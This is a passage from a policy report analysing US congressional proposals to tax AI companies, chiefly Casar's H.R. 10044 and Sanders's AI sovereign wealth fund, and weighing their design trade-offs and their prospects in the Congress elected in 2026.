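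The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. It covers AI data centers, the chips and other hardware in them, advanced robots, and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would therefore reach chipmakers such as Nvidia, which H.R. 10044 would tax only if they also developed or sold foundation models.

The company would pay by issuing new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half of the company. The other owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

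"One-time" is slightly misleading, because whenever the company issued more stock, including to employees, it would have to issue an equal amount to the government to keep the public's stake at half.

The fund could pay out up to 5 percent of its average market value each year, minus its running costs. The money would go to direct payments to Americans and to needs such as health care, education and housing, as Congress decided. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in the United States $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person, so these payments would use nearly all of the payout and leave little for the other needs.

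Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It still had no cosponsors in late September.

The table compares H.R. 10044 with four of these plans.

| Plan | What it taxes | Who pays | Rate | What triggers the tax | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | token value or AI revenue, whichever yields more | foundation model companies and some users of open-weight models | 2% or 3% at first | AI sales or use; the rate rises when U-4 passes 5% | people in grant-funded jobs and training |
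| Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | digital advertising revenue, AI-generated data and excess profits | the largest technology companies | AI use priced per 10 kilobytes; other rates not reported | advertising sales, AI use or high profits | laid-off workers, trainees, people in service jobs and small businesses |
| Wyden, August white paper | data centers' gross receipts | operators of US data centers | a share of receipts | running a data center | undecided, with priority for people AI harms |
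| Warren, May proposal | data centers' energy use | data center operators | none reported | using energy | the public, through health care, education and jobs |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | ownership of AI companies | companies with over $200 million in yearly AI receipts | 50% of all stock | passing $200 million, then any new issue of stock | everyone, through payments and public services |

### Unemployment benefits or public jobs

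Kelly and Casar both want AI companies to pay for helping workers. Kelly would raise a laid-off worker's unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of their old wage for 26 weeks, while Casar would pay an employer to give the worker a new job.

Under Kelly's bill, a worker who earned $60,000 a year, or about $1,154 a week, would get at least $865 a week, or $22,500 over 26 weeks. At the usual half of her wage, she would get $15,000. A public job at $100,000 a year, including benefits and management, would cost $50,000 for the same six months.

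Benefits therefore reach many more people for the same money. With $3 billion, the government could pay Kelly's full benefit to about 133,000 people at that wage or fund 30,000 public jobs for a year. If states kept paying half of each wage and the federal government added only another quarter, $3 billion would help 400,000 people. If AI put 1.7 million people out of work, raising unemployment by about one percentage point, the full benefit would cost $38 billion and public jobs $170 billion a year.

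The benefit might even leave her better off than some of Casar's jobs. The least that H.R. 10044 would allow is a 30-hour job at the federal minimum wage, which pays $217.50 a week, about a quarter of what Kelly would give her while she looks for work. But the job would come with health coverage and could last for years, while the benefit would stop after 26 weeks even if she hadn't found work.

Because of this time limit, the better choice depends mainly on how AI affects the labor market. If most people can find new work within six months, Kelly's plan supports them until they do, without the government having to create jobs for them. If whole occupations disappear and nothing replaces them, 26 weeks of benefits only delays the problem. Wyden's October bill would double the duration of benefits when unemployment jumps, but those benefits would also run out.

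High benefits can also slow the search for work. At 75 percent, the worker in the example would receive benefits at a rate of $45,000 a year, so a job at that salary would not raise her income until the benefits ran out. Some of the extra time spent searching is useful, because it can lead to a job that suits her better. Public jobs have a similar drawback, since people who settle into them may stop looking for ordinary work.

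The two approaches also differ in whom they leave out. Unemployment insurance covers people who recently had an employer and lost the job through no fault of their own. It pays nothing to new graduates who can't get a first job or to most freelancers. This gap is significant because the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for workers aged 22 to 25. H.R. 10044's jobs would be open to any adult. Kelly's service jobs would partly fill the gap. Gene Sperling, who also backed Casar's bill, praised them as a first chance for "entry level workers being squeezed out by AI."

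States already have offices to pay unemployment benefits, whereas the Work Protection Administration would have to start from nothing. But states might struggle to apply Kelly's formula. In 2020, Congress wanted to raise benefits to match people's lost wages but settled for a flat increase of $600 a week, largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage for each worker.

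Finally, public jobs produce useful goods and services, such as a repaired school or care for an elderly person. If the work is worth $60,000 to the people who use it, the net cost of a $100,000 job is $40,000. Benefits don't directly produce goods or services, but they keep families fed and let people look after their own children.

Ro Khanna has his own job-creation plan, "Work for America." His cosponsorship of Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, suggests that he sees the two as compatible. Kelly's and Casar's ideas could also work together, with workers receiving benefits for the first six months and then a public job if they were still out of work. Neither bill combines them this way, and Congress would have to fund both the benefits and the jobs.

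### Stock or a yearly tax

Sanders and Casar are close allies, but Casar's tax would give the public a small part of an AI company's sales each year, while Sanders's plan would give it half of the company, and so half of anything the company might earn in the future.

The table shows what the government would get from a hypothetical developer now, if the company grew fivefold, and if it failed. The developer has $10 billion in yearly AI revenue, no profit, and a market value of $200 billion. The amounts are calculated assuming government ownership does not itself change the company's value.

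| | Now | After growing fivefold | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $10 billion | $50 billion | none |
| Market value | $200 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| Yearly tax under H.R. 10044 at 3% | $300 million | $1.5 billion | none |
| Public stake under S. 4825 | $100 billion | $500 billion | none |
| Most the fund could pay out in a year (5%) | $5 billion | $25 billion | none |

The amounts under Sanders's bill are much larger. At $300 million a year, Casar's tax would take more than 300 years to bring in $100 billion. But the tax would bring in cash from the start. If the company later failed, the government would keep the tax it had collected, while the public stake would be worthless, and S. 4825 forbids the fund to bail the company out.

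The main weakness in Sanders's plan is that the fund may lack the cash for its payouts. A developer without profits has no dividends to pay, and established technology companies pay out much less than 5 percent of their value each year. The bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. It doesn't forbid sales, but selling 5 percent of the shares every year would halve the public's holding in about 14 years. Without sales, the fund would have to wait for dividends, or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. The promised $1,000 a year is therefore much less certain than the size of the fund suggests.

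The payments could also vary a lot. According to the bill's own findings, Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. AI stocks may well be more volatile than a diversified fund, and a crash in AI shares would cut everyone's dividend at once.

Casar's tax would cost an unprofitable developer $300 million that it would otherwise spend on computing or salaries. Sanders's tax would cost it no cash at first, but would make it harder to raise more. If the company sold $1 billion of new stock to investors, it would be worth $1 billion more. The government would own half of that increase without having paid for it, so the existing private owners would lose $500 million. AI developers raise enormous sums from investors, so this could slow them down more than a 3 percent tax.

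The larger difference is in who would control the companies. H.R. 10044 would leave every business decision to a company's owners and managers. Under S. 4825, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many of each company's directors as those shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. In principle, the commission could press a developer to delay a product that would eliminate many jobs, which the tax in Casar's bill could not do directly, whatever its rate.

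The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Those rules would keep a president from simply appointing friends but would also bring party politics into the boardrooms of half a dozen of the country's largest companies.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government can't regulate, investigate and buy from companies neutrally while it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He has a point, because a commission that wanted a larger dividend would have a reason to go easy on a company whose products were eliminating jobs. Casar's tax creates a weaker version of the same conflict, since the jobs fund would also take in more as AI companies sold more. DeHaven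 adds that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources the government already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and research, so the public has a claim on the wealth. His argument supports giving the public a share but doesn't explain why that share should be half.

S. 4825 would also break up companies that do more than AI. Google would have to separate its AI business from its search and advertising business within 90 days. The government's breakup of AT&T in the 1980s took two years. Google's two businesses could not share directors or own stock in each other, and the AI company could not lend money to the other business. The separation would keep the government from ending up with half of Google's advertising business, but the advertising business could no longer use its profits to buy stock in the AI company. H.R.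 10044 takes a much simpler approach to Google and would count some of the payments between its different parts as taxable revenue.

Congress could pass both bills, but once the government owned half of a company, half of the cost of Casar's tax on it would fall on the public's shares. The tax would then partly move money from the wealth fund to the jobs program.

### Which proposals have support from both parties

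The clearest pattern is that individual Democrats found Republican partners for other proposals but not for their tax bills. Kelly had two for his labor data bill and none for his tax bill, although he had predicted bipartisan support for legislation on AI's costs, according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*. Jacobs worked with Obernolte on the commission and with Moylan on layoff disclosure, but only Democrats joined her on H.R. 10044. Republicans are evidently willing to work with both of them, so the content of the tax bills explains the lack of Republican support better than personal or party hostility does.

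The measures with Republican sponsors would collect information from companies or give them money, while the plans from Casar, Kelly, Wyden, Warren and Sanders would take money or stock from them. Republicans don't reject every demand on business, since Hawley would make large companies file quarterly reports. New spending alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Lawler supports a training credit that would cost the Treasury $1 billion a year if employers claimed an average of $1,000 for each of a million workers.

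Public ownership also has some Republican backing. President Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has since taken stakes in steel, chip and rare earth companies. But it acquired those stakes through deals with particular companies, and the order did not single out AI. No Republican had joined Sanders's bill by late September.

Bills to collect information are easier to support because each side can expect the findings to prove it right. Hawley and Warner cite forecasts of high unemployment as the reason to collect data, while Banks says that to stay ahead of China, the country must understand how AI is changing work. A senator who thinks fears of job losses are exaggerated can vote for the same survey as one who expects a disaster, but has little reason to vote for a tax based on those fears.

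Foushee and Casar introduced their GAO bill without a Republican cosponsor, although it calls for an inexpensive study and would impose no taxes or obligations on employers. Casar's reputation as the leader of House progressives may have deterred some Republicans, or he and Foushee may not have looked for a Republican partner.

Voters seem more open to an AI tax than Republicans in Congress. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another poll, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations "that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. The second poll described a tax on layoffs, which is closer to H.R. 10044's rule for open-weight models than to its tax on every AI sale. Advocacy groups published both polls, and neither mentioned Casar's bill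 by name.

Support from both parties has not yet produced a law. None of these proposals appears to have passed either house, and the Gottheimer-Lawler credit spent at least four months in Ways and Means without advancing. Some AI bills on other subjects have done better. By August, the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make and share them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). That bill addresses a harm that members can already see, and it requires no money from the federal budget.

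## The bill's chances in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, so from January they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. That helps the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House. But President Trump, whose term runs until January 20, 2029, will be in office throughout the new Congress and can veto anything it passes.

### The new majorities and the sponsors

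Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262 seats. The Senate's Democratic caucus, which includes two independents, will have 56 of the 100 seats, up from 47 (Altimari and Lesniewski, November 17, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*).

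Once H.R. 10044 lapses on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number and ask members to cosponsor it again. They could also revise it. For example, its money for labor statistics starts in fiscal year 2027, which will have begun three months earlier. Adding an exemption for exports and a credit for tax that a supplier has already paid would address two of the more practical criticisms.

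No sponsor appears to have announced plans to reintroduce the bill. Casar is returning and will again chair the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which will have more than 100 members, according to *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus' progressive agenda* (2026), a Texas Tribune article in The Gilmer Mirror. As chair, he will meet weekly with Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker. Foushee and Jacobs hold strongly Democratic seats, so they are probably returning too.

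In the same article, Casar described a package he calls the "battleship bill." It includes federal money for child care, higher overtime pay, and action against technology companies that use AI and personal data to raise prices. The AI tax is not among the examples given.

### The new committee chairs

Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on Education and Workforce, chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023 and is next in line to chair it again. If the committee kept its 37 seats and divided them in the same proportion as the full House, Democrats would have about 22. Casar could then lose three Democratic votes and still win a committee vote without Republican support. In the current Congress he would have needed three Republican votes.

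Richard Neal of Massachusetts is in line to chair Ways and Means for the second time, according to *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center* (Bramwell, 2026). Neither Neal nor Scott seems to have said publicly what he thinks of an AI tax. Neal's record suggests he would tax large companies in a more traditional way. In September 2021, his committee approved raising the top corporate income tax rate from 21 to 26.5 percent.

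The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so Neal is important to every AI tax plan. Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden can write their plans in the Senate, but they need to attach them to a House tax bill. Neal could choose Casar's plan, a House version of Kelly's, a data center tax or none of them.

The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate on the House floor, will also have a new chair. Its current chair, Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, lost her seat after a recount, Curran reported in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*. Jim McGovern, the committee's senior Democrat, is set to replace her, according to CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027*, which also covers Neal's new position. McGovern signed Casar's August letter asking for hearings with AI executives.

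The bill would also need a Senate sponsor. Bernie Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labor, which would handle the job grants. He is Casar's closest ally in the Senate, although he has his own plan for AI companies. The Finance Committee would handle the tax, and its likely chair, Wyden, would rather tax data centers.

### What Democratic leaders want first

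Four days after the election, House leaders planned to begin with healthcare and an end to the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Jeffries has since promised a vote on the pro-union PRO Act within 100 days. He also wants to lower the Medicare eligibility age to 50, The Gilmer Mirror reported. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer plans to start with stock trading, healthcare and tariffs, according to PBS News' *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading* (2026).

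Casar has not put the AI tax at the top of his list. *The Progressive Agenda* (Lacy, 2026) reports that on the day after the election, he said he wanted the first ten House bills to focus on "costs and healthcare and corruption." Pete Aguilar, the incoming majority whip, named the same three subjects two weeks later in a post reprinted in *Our Wins Of The Week* (The Big Picture, 2026). Casar expects the first big votes to be on a ban on stock trading by politicians and a minimum wage of $20 to $25 an hour.

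That minimum wage, $20 an hour, would raise pay for the lowest-paid 30-hour job in his jobs program from $11,310 to $31,200 a year, so the fund could pay for fewer of those jobs.

AI comes lower on these lists, and the Democrats who want to act on it quickly are mostly thinking of safety rules. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argued on December 1 that the party can't wait until 2028 to pass "guardrails" (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). She and Republican Jay Obernolte already have a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models.

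Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, expects Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he also mentions possible measures to make developers liable for harm and halt data center construction. He does not mention a jobs tax. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith writes that the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

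A frontier model bill has some advantages over Casar's. It already has a Republican sponsor, it would cost the government little, and the recent hacking incidents give Congress an obvious reason to act now. The case for a jobs tax still depends mostly on expected layoffs.

### Divisions among Democrats

With 260 Democrats in the House, Casar could lose 42 of them and still have the 218 votes he needs. If 100 progressives voted for the bill, he would need 118 of the other 160 Democrats, or almost three-quarters. Most of his caucus had not cosponsored the bill by late August, so even those 100 votes are not certain.

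*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites Casar and Jacobs's tax as typical of the progressives' AI agenda. It reports that business-friendly Democrats often prefer milder versions of progressive ideas, such as agreements that compensate communities for data centers instead of a ban on building them. Some others want to start with widely accepted measures, such as disclosure rules and protections for children, and another group follows the priorities of AI safety organizations. One party insider told the reporters, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

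A milder version of H.R. 10044 might set the tax at zero until unemployment rises, or fund a small trial of public jobs from general revenue. If the tax started at zero, Casar would have to decide whether it was worth having when it raised nothing in normal years, though it would put the trigger into law before a crisis.

The House Democrats' AI commission could influence the bill's chances. Two of its co-chairs propose different remedies, Foushee the tax and Josh Gottheimer a training credit. A third, Ted Lieu of California, has just won election as chair of the House Democratic caucus. The commission's endorsement would show moderates that the tax has support beyond the Progressive Caucus.

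The Senate could be harder, because many of the new Democratic senators won in Republican states and ran on different platforms. Adam Hamilton won in Kansas as a religious moderate, while Annie Andrews attacked data centers in South Carolina. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) concluded that the party has no single mandate on AI.

In 2021, President Biden and most Democrats supported Neal's corporate tax increase. But the party held only 50 Senate seats and needed every vote, so it dropped the increase when Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, then a Democrat, opposed higher tax rates. Democrats will have a larger Senate margin in the new Congress.

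### The votes each route needs

The table assumes that all members vote, every Democrat supports the bill and Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs.

| Route | Votes to pass the House | Votes to pass the Senate | Republicans needed to pass it | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 218 | 60 to end debate | 4 senators | 30 representatives and 11 senators |
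| Budget reconciliation | 218 | 51 | none | 30 representatives and 11 senators |
| Part of a larger package | 218 | usually 60 to end debate | 4 senators | 30 representatives and 11 senators |

An ordinary bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. Josh Hawley is the most plausible of the four Republicans the bill would need, because he has said that taxing AI companies is "not bad". The other three are much harder to name. Jon Husted of Ohio, who worked with Democrats on measuring AI job losses, lost his seat to Sherrod Brown.

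Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. Even a very popular bill on union contracts fell well short of that in the House in June, when 20 Republicans voted for it. Casar would need 30 votes from a smaller group of House Republicans, and he would be asking them to support a new tax.

Trump has not said how he would treat this bill, but after the election he threatened to use his veto against the new Congress, Lacy reported. He is also close to the AI industry. According to Franzen, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped shape the administration's September agreement with AI companies. The agreement relies on voluntary commitments but leaves room for later legislation.

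Hashim thinks Trump may now sign AI legislation that would have been "unthinkable a year ago." He expects companies to soften their opposition to regulation as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. This reasoning applies better to safety rules than to the tax, because a company that might accept rules to improve its reputation would probably be less willing to give up 3 percent of its revenue every year for the same benefit.

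The full bill is very unlikely to become law before 2029. A House vote is more plausible, and it would help the sponsors even if the bill went no further, because they would learn which Democrats object and why. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, the sponsors could return in the next Congress with a version tested by that vote.

### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation is a procedure for bills that change federal taxes and spending. Both chambers first pass a budget resolution with instructions for particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The president does not sign that resolution, so Trump could not stop the process from starting. The committees then write the bill. The Senate limits debate on it to 20 hours, so ending debate does not require 60 votes.

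Democrats could lose five of their 56 senators and still pass a reconciliation bill with 51. They could not rely on a 50–50 tie, because the Republican vice president, JD Vance, would break it.

The president could still veto the bill. In January 2016, President Obama vetoed a Republican reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of his healthcare law, and Republicans could not override him. They did learn from the attempt which provisions the Senate's rules allowed. They tried again in 2017 with a Republican president and failed, partly because some senators who had voted for repeal when a veto was certain would not support plans that could become law. Casar would probably lose a few Democratic votes for the same reason if the bill could become law.

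The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate Parliamentarian advises on the objection, and 60 senators must vote to keep a provision that breaks the rule. The Parliamentarian would judge each part of H.R. 10044 separately.

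| Part of the bill | Likely result under the Byrd rule | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates and unemployment trigger | fits, because they determine revenue | none needed |
| Charge on companies that use open-weight models to reduce workforce costs | probably fits, if it raises more than a trivial amount | a simpler test of who owes it |
| Job grants | fit if the fund can spend without yearly approval | provide the money in the bill itself |
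| Work Protection Administration | doubtful, because creating an agency is mainly an organizational change | give the money to an existing Labor Department office |
| Pay, leave and human-work rules | uncertain | apply them only as conditions of a grant |
| Labor statistics | breaks the rule if the bill only authorizes later spending | provide the $100 million directly |

The tax is the easier half of the bill to estimate. Its rate would depend on unemployment, but Congress's estimators routinely work with uncertain revenue. They would probably count little revenue from the higher rates, though. If they forecast a U-4 unemployment rate below 5 percent, most of the estimated revenue would come from the starting rates of 2 and 3 percent.

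The new agency would be harder to include in a reconciliation bill. In 2021 the Parliamentarian advised that Democrats could not use reconciliation to pass a $15 minimum wage, even though the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The case for keeping H.R. 10044's pay and leave rules is stronger because they would cover only jobs that the government pays for, while the minimum wage would have applied to employers across the country. In 2022, Democrats used reconciliation to offer larger clean energy tax credits to companies that paid prevailing wages.

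A less obvious problem is that the jobs fund might spend more than the tax adds to federal revenue. If a developer pays $300 million in excise tax, it has less money for profits and wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. Congress's tax estimators usually lower their estimate of an excise tax's revenue by somewhat less than a quarter to account for this. A tax that collected $10 billion a year would add only about $8 billion, so if the fund spent the full $10 billion, the annual deficit would grow by about $2 billion.

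This could break another part of the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that increase deficits after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. The sponsors could limit spending to about three-quarters of receipts. At $100,000 per job, a fund that collected $10 billion would then pay for about 75,000 jobs instead of 100,000.

Reconciliation would also bring competition for the tax's revenue. Democratic leaders want to expand Medicare and would be looking for ways to pay for it. Neal might like the tax but prefer to spend the revenue on healthcare.

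### A place in a larger package

Congress often attaches small measures to a bill it has to pass, such as one to keep the government open. A president is less willing to veto a measure if that means vetoing a whole spending bill. But Democrats can use this pressure only a few times, and their leaders would probably use it for healthcare or the war before a tax on AI companies.

Including the proposal in an AI bill might work better. Democrats could ask for help for workers in return for supporting the national rulebook that the White House and much of the industry want. They could win money for training or a trial of public jobs this way. A tax that rises with unemployment would be a much larger demand. Several of the unions Casar needs also want to keep the state laws.

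A tax package is another possibility. The new division of power makes sweeping tax legislation less likely but leaves room for targeted bipartisan measures, according to Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*. The training credit from Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is such a measure, but H.R. 10044's tax would qualify only if Republicans changed their minds about it.

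### What the polls show

Three polls suggest that AI taxes are popular, but none was about Casar's bill. Ramzanali cites the first two, and the third comes from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Research and others, for Project 270 | October 2026 | registered voters in presidential battleground states | new taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% in favor |
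| Justice Research Group, for Working Families Power | June 2026 | working-class voters | taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers | 69% in favor |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | midterm voters | importance of AI and data centers | 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote |

The first two polls come from advocacy groups, which tend to publish results that help their case. Support in both is high enough that a more neutral question would probably still get substantial support. The Working Families Power wording is the most favorable to Casar's idea because it states that the companies replace workers and that the money helps those workers.

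The exit poll comes from a news organization, but it combines AI with data centers. A voter who worried about her electricity bill would count in the 56 percent even if she had no opinion on layoffs. Local votes against data centers are weak evidence of support for a jobs tax for the same reason.

There is less evidence on public jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which public jobs were more popular than cash, but respondents were considering a future where robots do most of the work. Even in that scenario, public jobs lacked majority support, and respondents were not asked whether they would pay for such jobs now.

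### If unemployment rises

A large rise in unemployment would improve the jobs program's chances more than the tax's. In February 2009, with unemployment above 8 percent, Congress passed a stimulus law of almost $800 billion with the votes of three Republican senators. In March 2020, the Senate approved about $2 trillion in pandemic relief by 96 to 0, and Trump signed it. Congress borrowed the money both times, because raising taxes in a recession takes money out of the economy when people are already spending less.

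H.R. 10044 is badly timed for such an emergency because its tax would start a year after the president signed it. If Congress passed the bill during a crisis, the government would have to borrow to begin hiring at once. Many members might then question the need for the tax. Casar would answer that AI companies should repay the cost later, as they would under Kelly's plan.

Republican presidents have accepted public jobs programs before. In December 1970, Richard Nixon vetoed a Democratic jobs bill, objecting to permanent public employment and comparing it to the Works Progress Administration. Seven months later he signed the Emergency Employment Act, which paid for temporary public jobs without a special tax and released its main funding when unemployment was at least 4.5 percent. Unemployment was about 6 percent both times, so the redesign mattered more to his decision than any change in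 the economy.

A similar compromise today would drop the bill's preference for permanent jobs and probably its tax. It would keep the unemployment trigger.

The cause of the layoffs would matter too. If companies replaced large numbers of workers with AI, Democrats would have a strong argument for taxing the AI industry. If the war or tariffs caused a recession, the same rise in unemployment would do little to support that argument. And if young people found it harder to get a first job, the national unemployment rate might hardly move, even though many of their parents would want Congress to act.

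A crash in the AI industry would be the most awkward scenario for the bill. On October 29, Casar and Maxine Waters of California introduced a resolution opposing any bailout if an AI bubble bursts and supporting "aggressive federal action" to protect workers, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Foushee and Pramila Jayapal joined them, though Jayapal had not cosponsored the tax bill by late August.

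In that scenario, the jobs fund would depend on the companies whose collapse had caused the layoffs. If taxable sales fell from $100 billion to $40 billion, a 3 percent tax would raise $1.2 billion instead of $3 billion. The rate would have to rise to 7.5 percent to raise the original $3 billion, and some of the companies paying it might be close to bankruptcy. Casar would then need money from elsewhere to carry out his resolution.

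### Parts that could pass alone

The funding for labor statistics has the best chance of passing. It would cost little and need no new agency, and Republicans such as Jim Banks and Todd Young already want better data.

Some of the training provisions could also survive. Congress has been trying for years to renew the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and members of both parties support job training, although Republicans want employers to lead it. Casar could request grants for workers whose occupations are shrinking because of AI. The grants would need ordinary federal funding instead of revenue from the AI tax.

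A small trial of public jobs would be harder to pass but more useful to him. For $100 million, the Labor Department could fund about 1,000 jobs in a few counties for a year. It could compare those counties with similar ones, count how many workers were previously unemployed and check whether cities used the grants to replace existing staff. The trial would be too small to affect national unemployment, but it would give Congress evidence on the questions critics ask about public jobs.

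The tax is the part of the bill least likely to pass on its own while Trump is president. It could return after 2028 as a way to pay for another program, and a future Congress might keep the revenue measure but drop tokens.

### What would change the odds

The number of cosponsors in January and February would be the earliest useful sign of the bill's chances. If 80 or 90 progressives signed at once, Casar could show Jeffries that the tax had substantial support. If the number stayed near four, moderates would have no reason to take a difficult position. A first cosponsor from Ways and Means would be especially valuable.

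An official revenue estimate would help the sponsors answer questions about cost, though it might disappoint supporters who expect the tax to pay for millions of jobs. A hearing by Neal would matter more than one by Scott, whose committee is friendlier to public jobs but cannot approve the tax.

AI companies could also affect the bill's chances. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3 percent levy on model revenue, so he could conceivably endorse the bill. His endorsement would make it harder for other developers to call the rate ruinous and might make it easier for a few Republicans to support the bill. A campaign against it by the whole industry would make support less likely, especially among new members from competitive districts, who face voters again in 2028.
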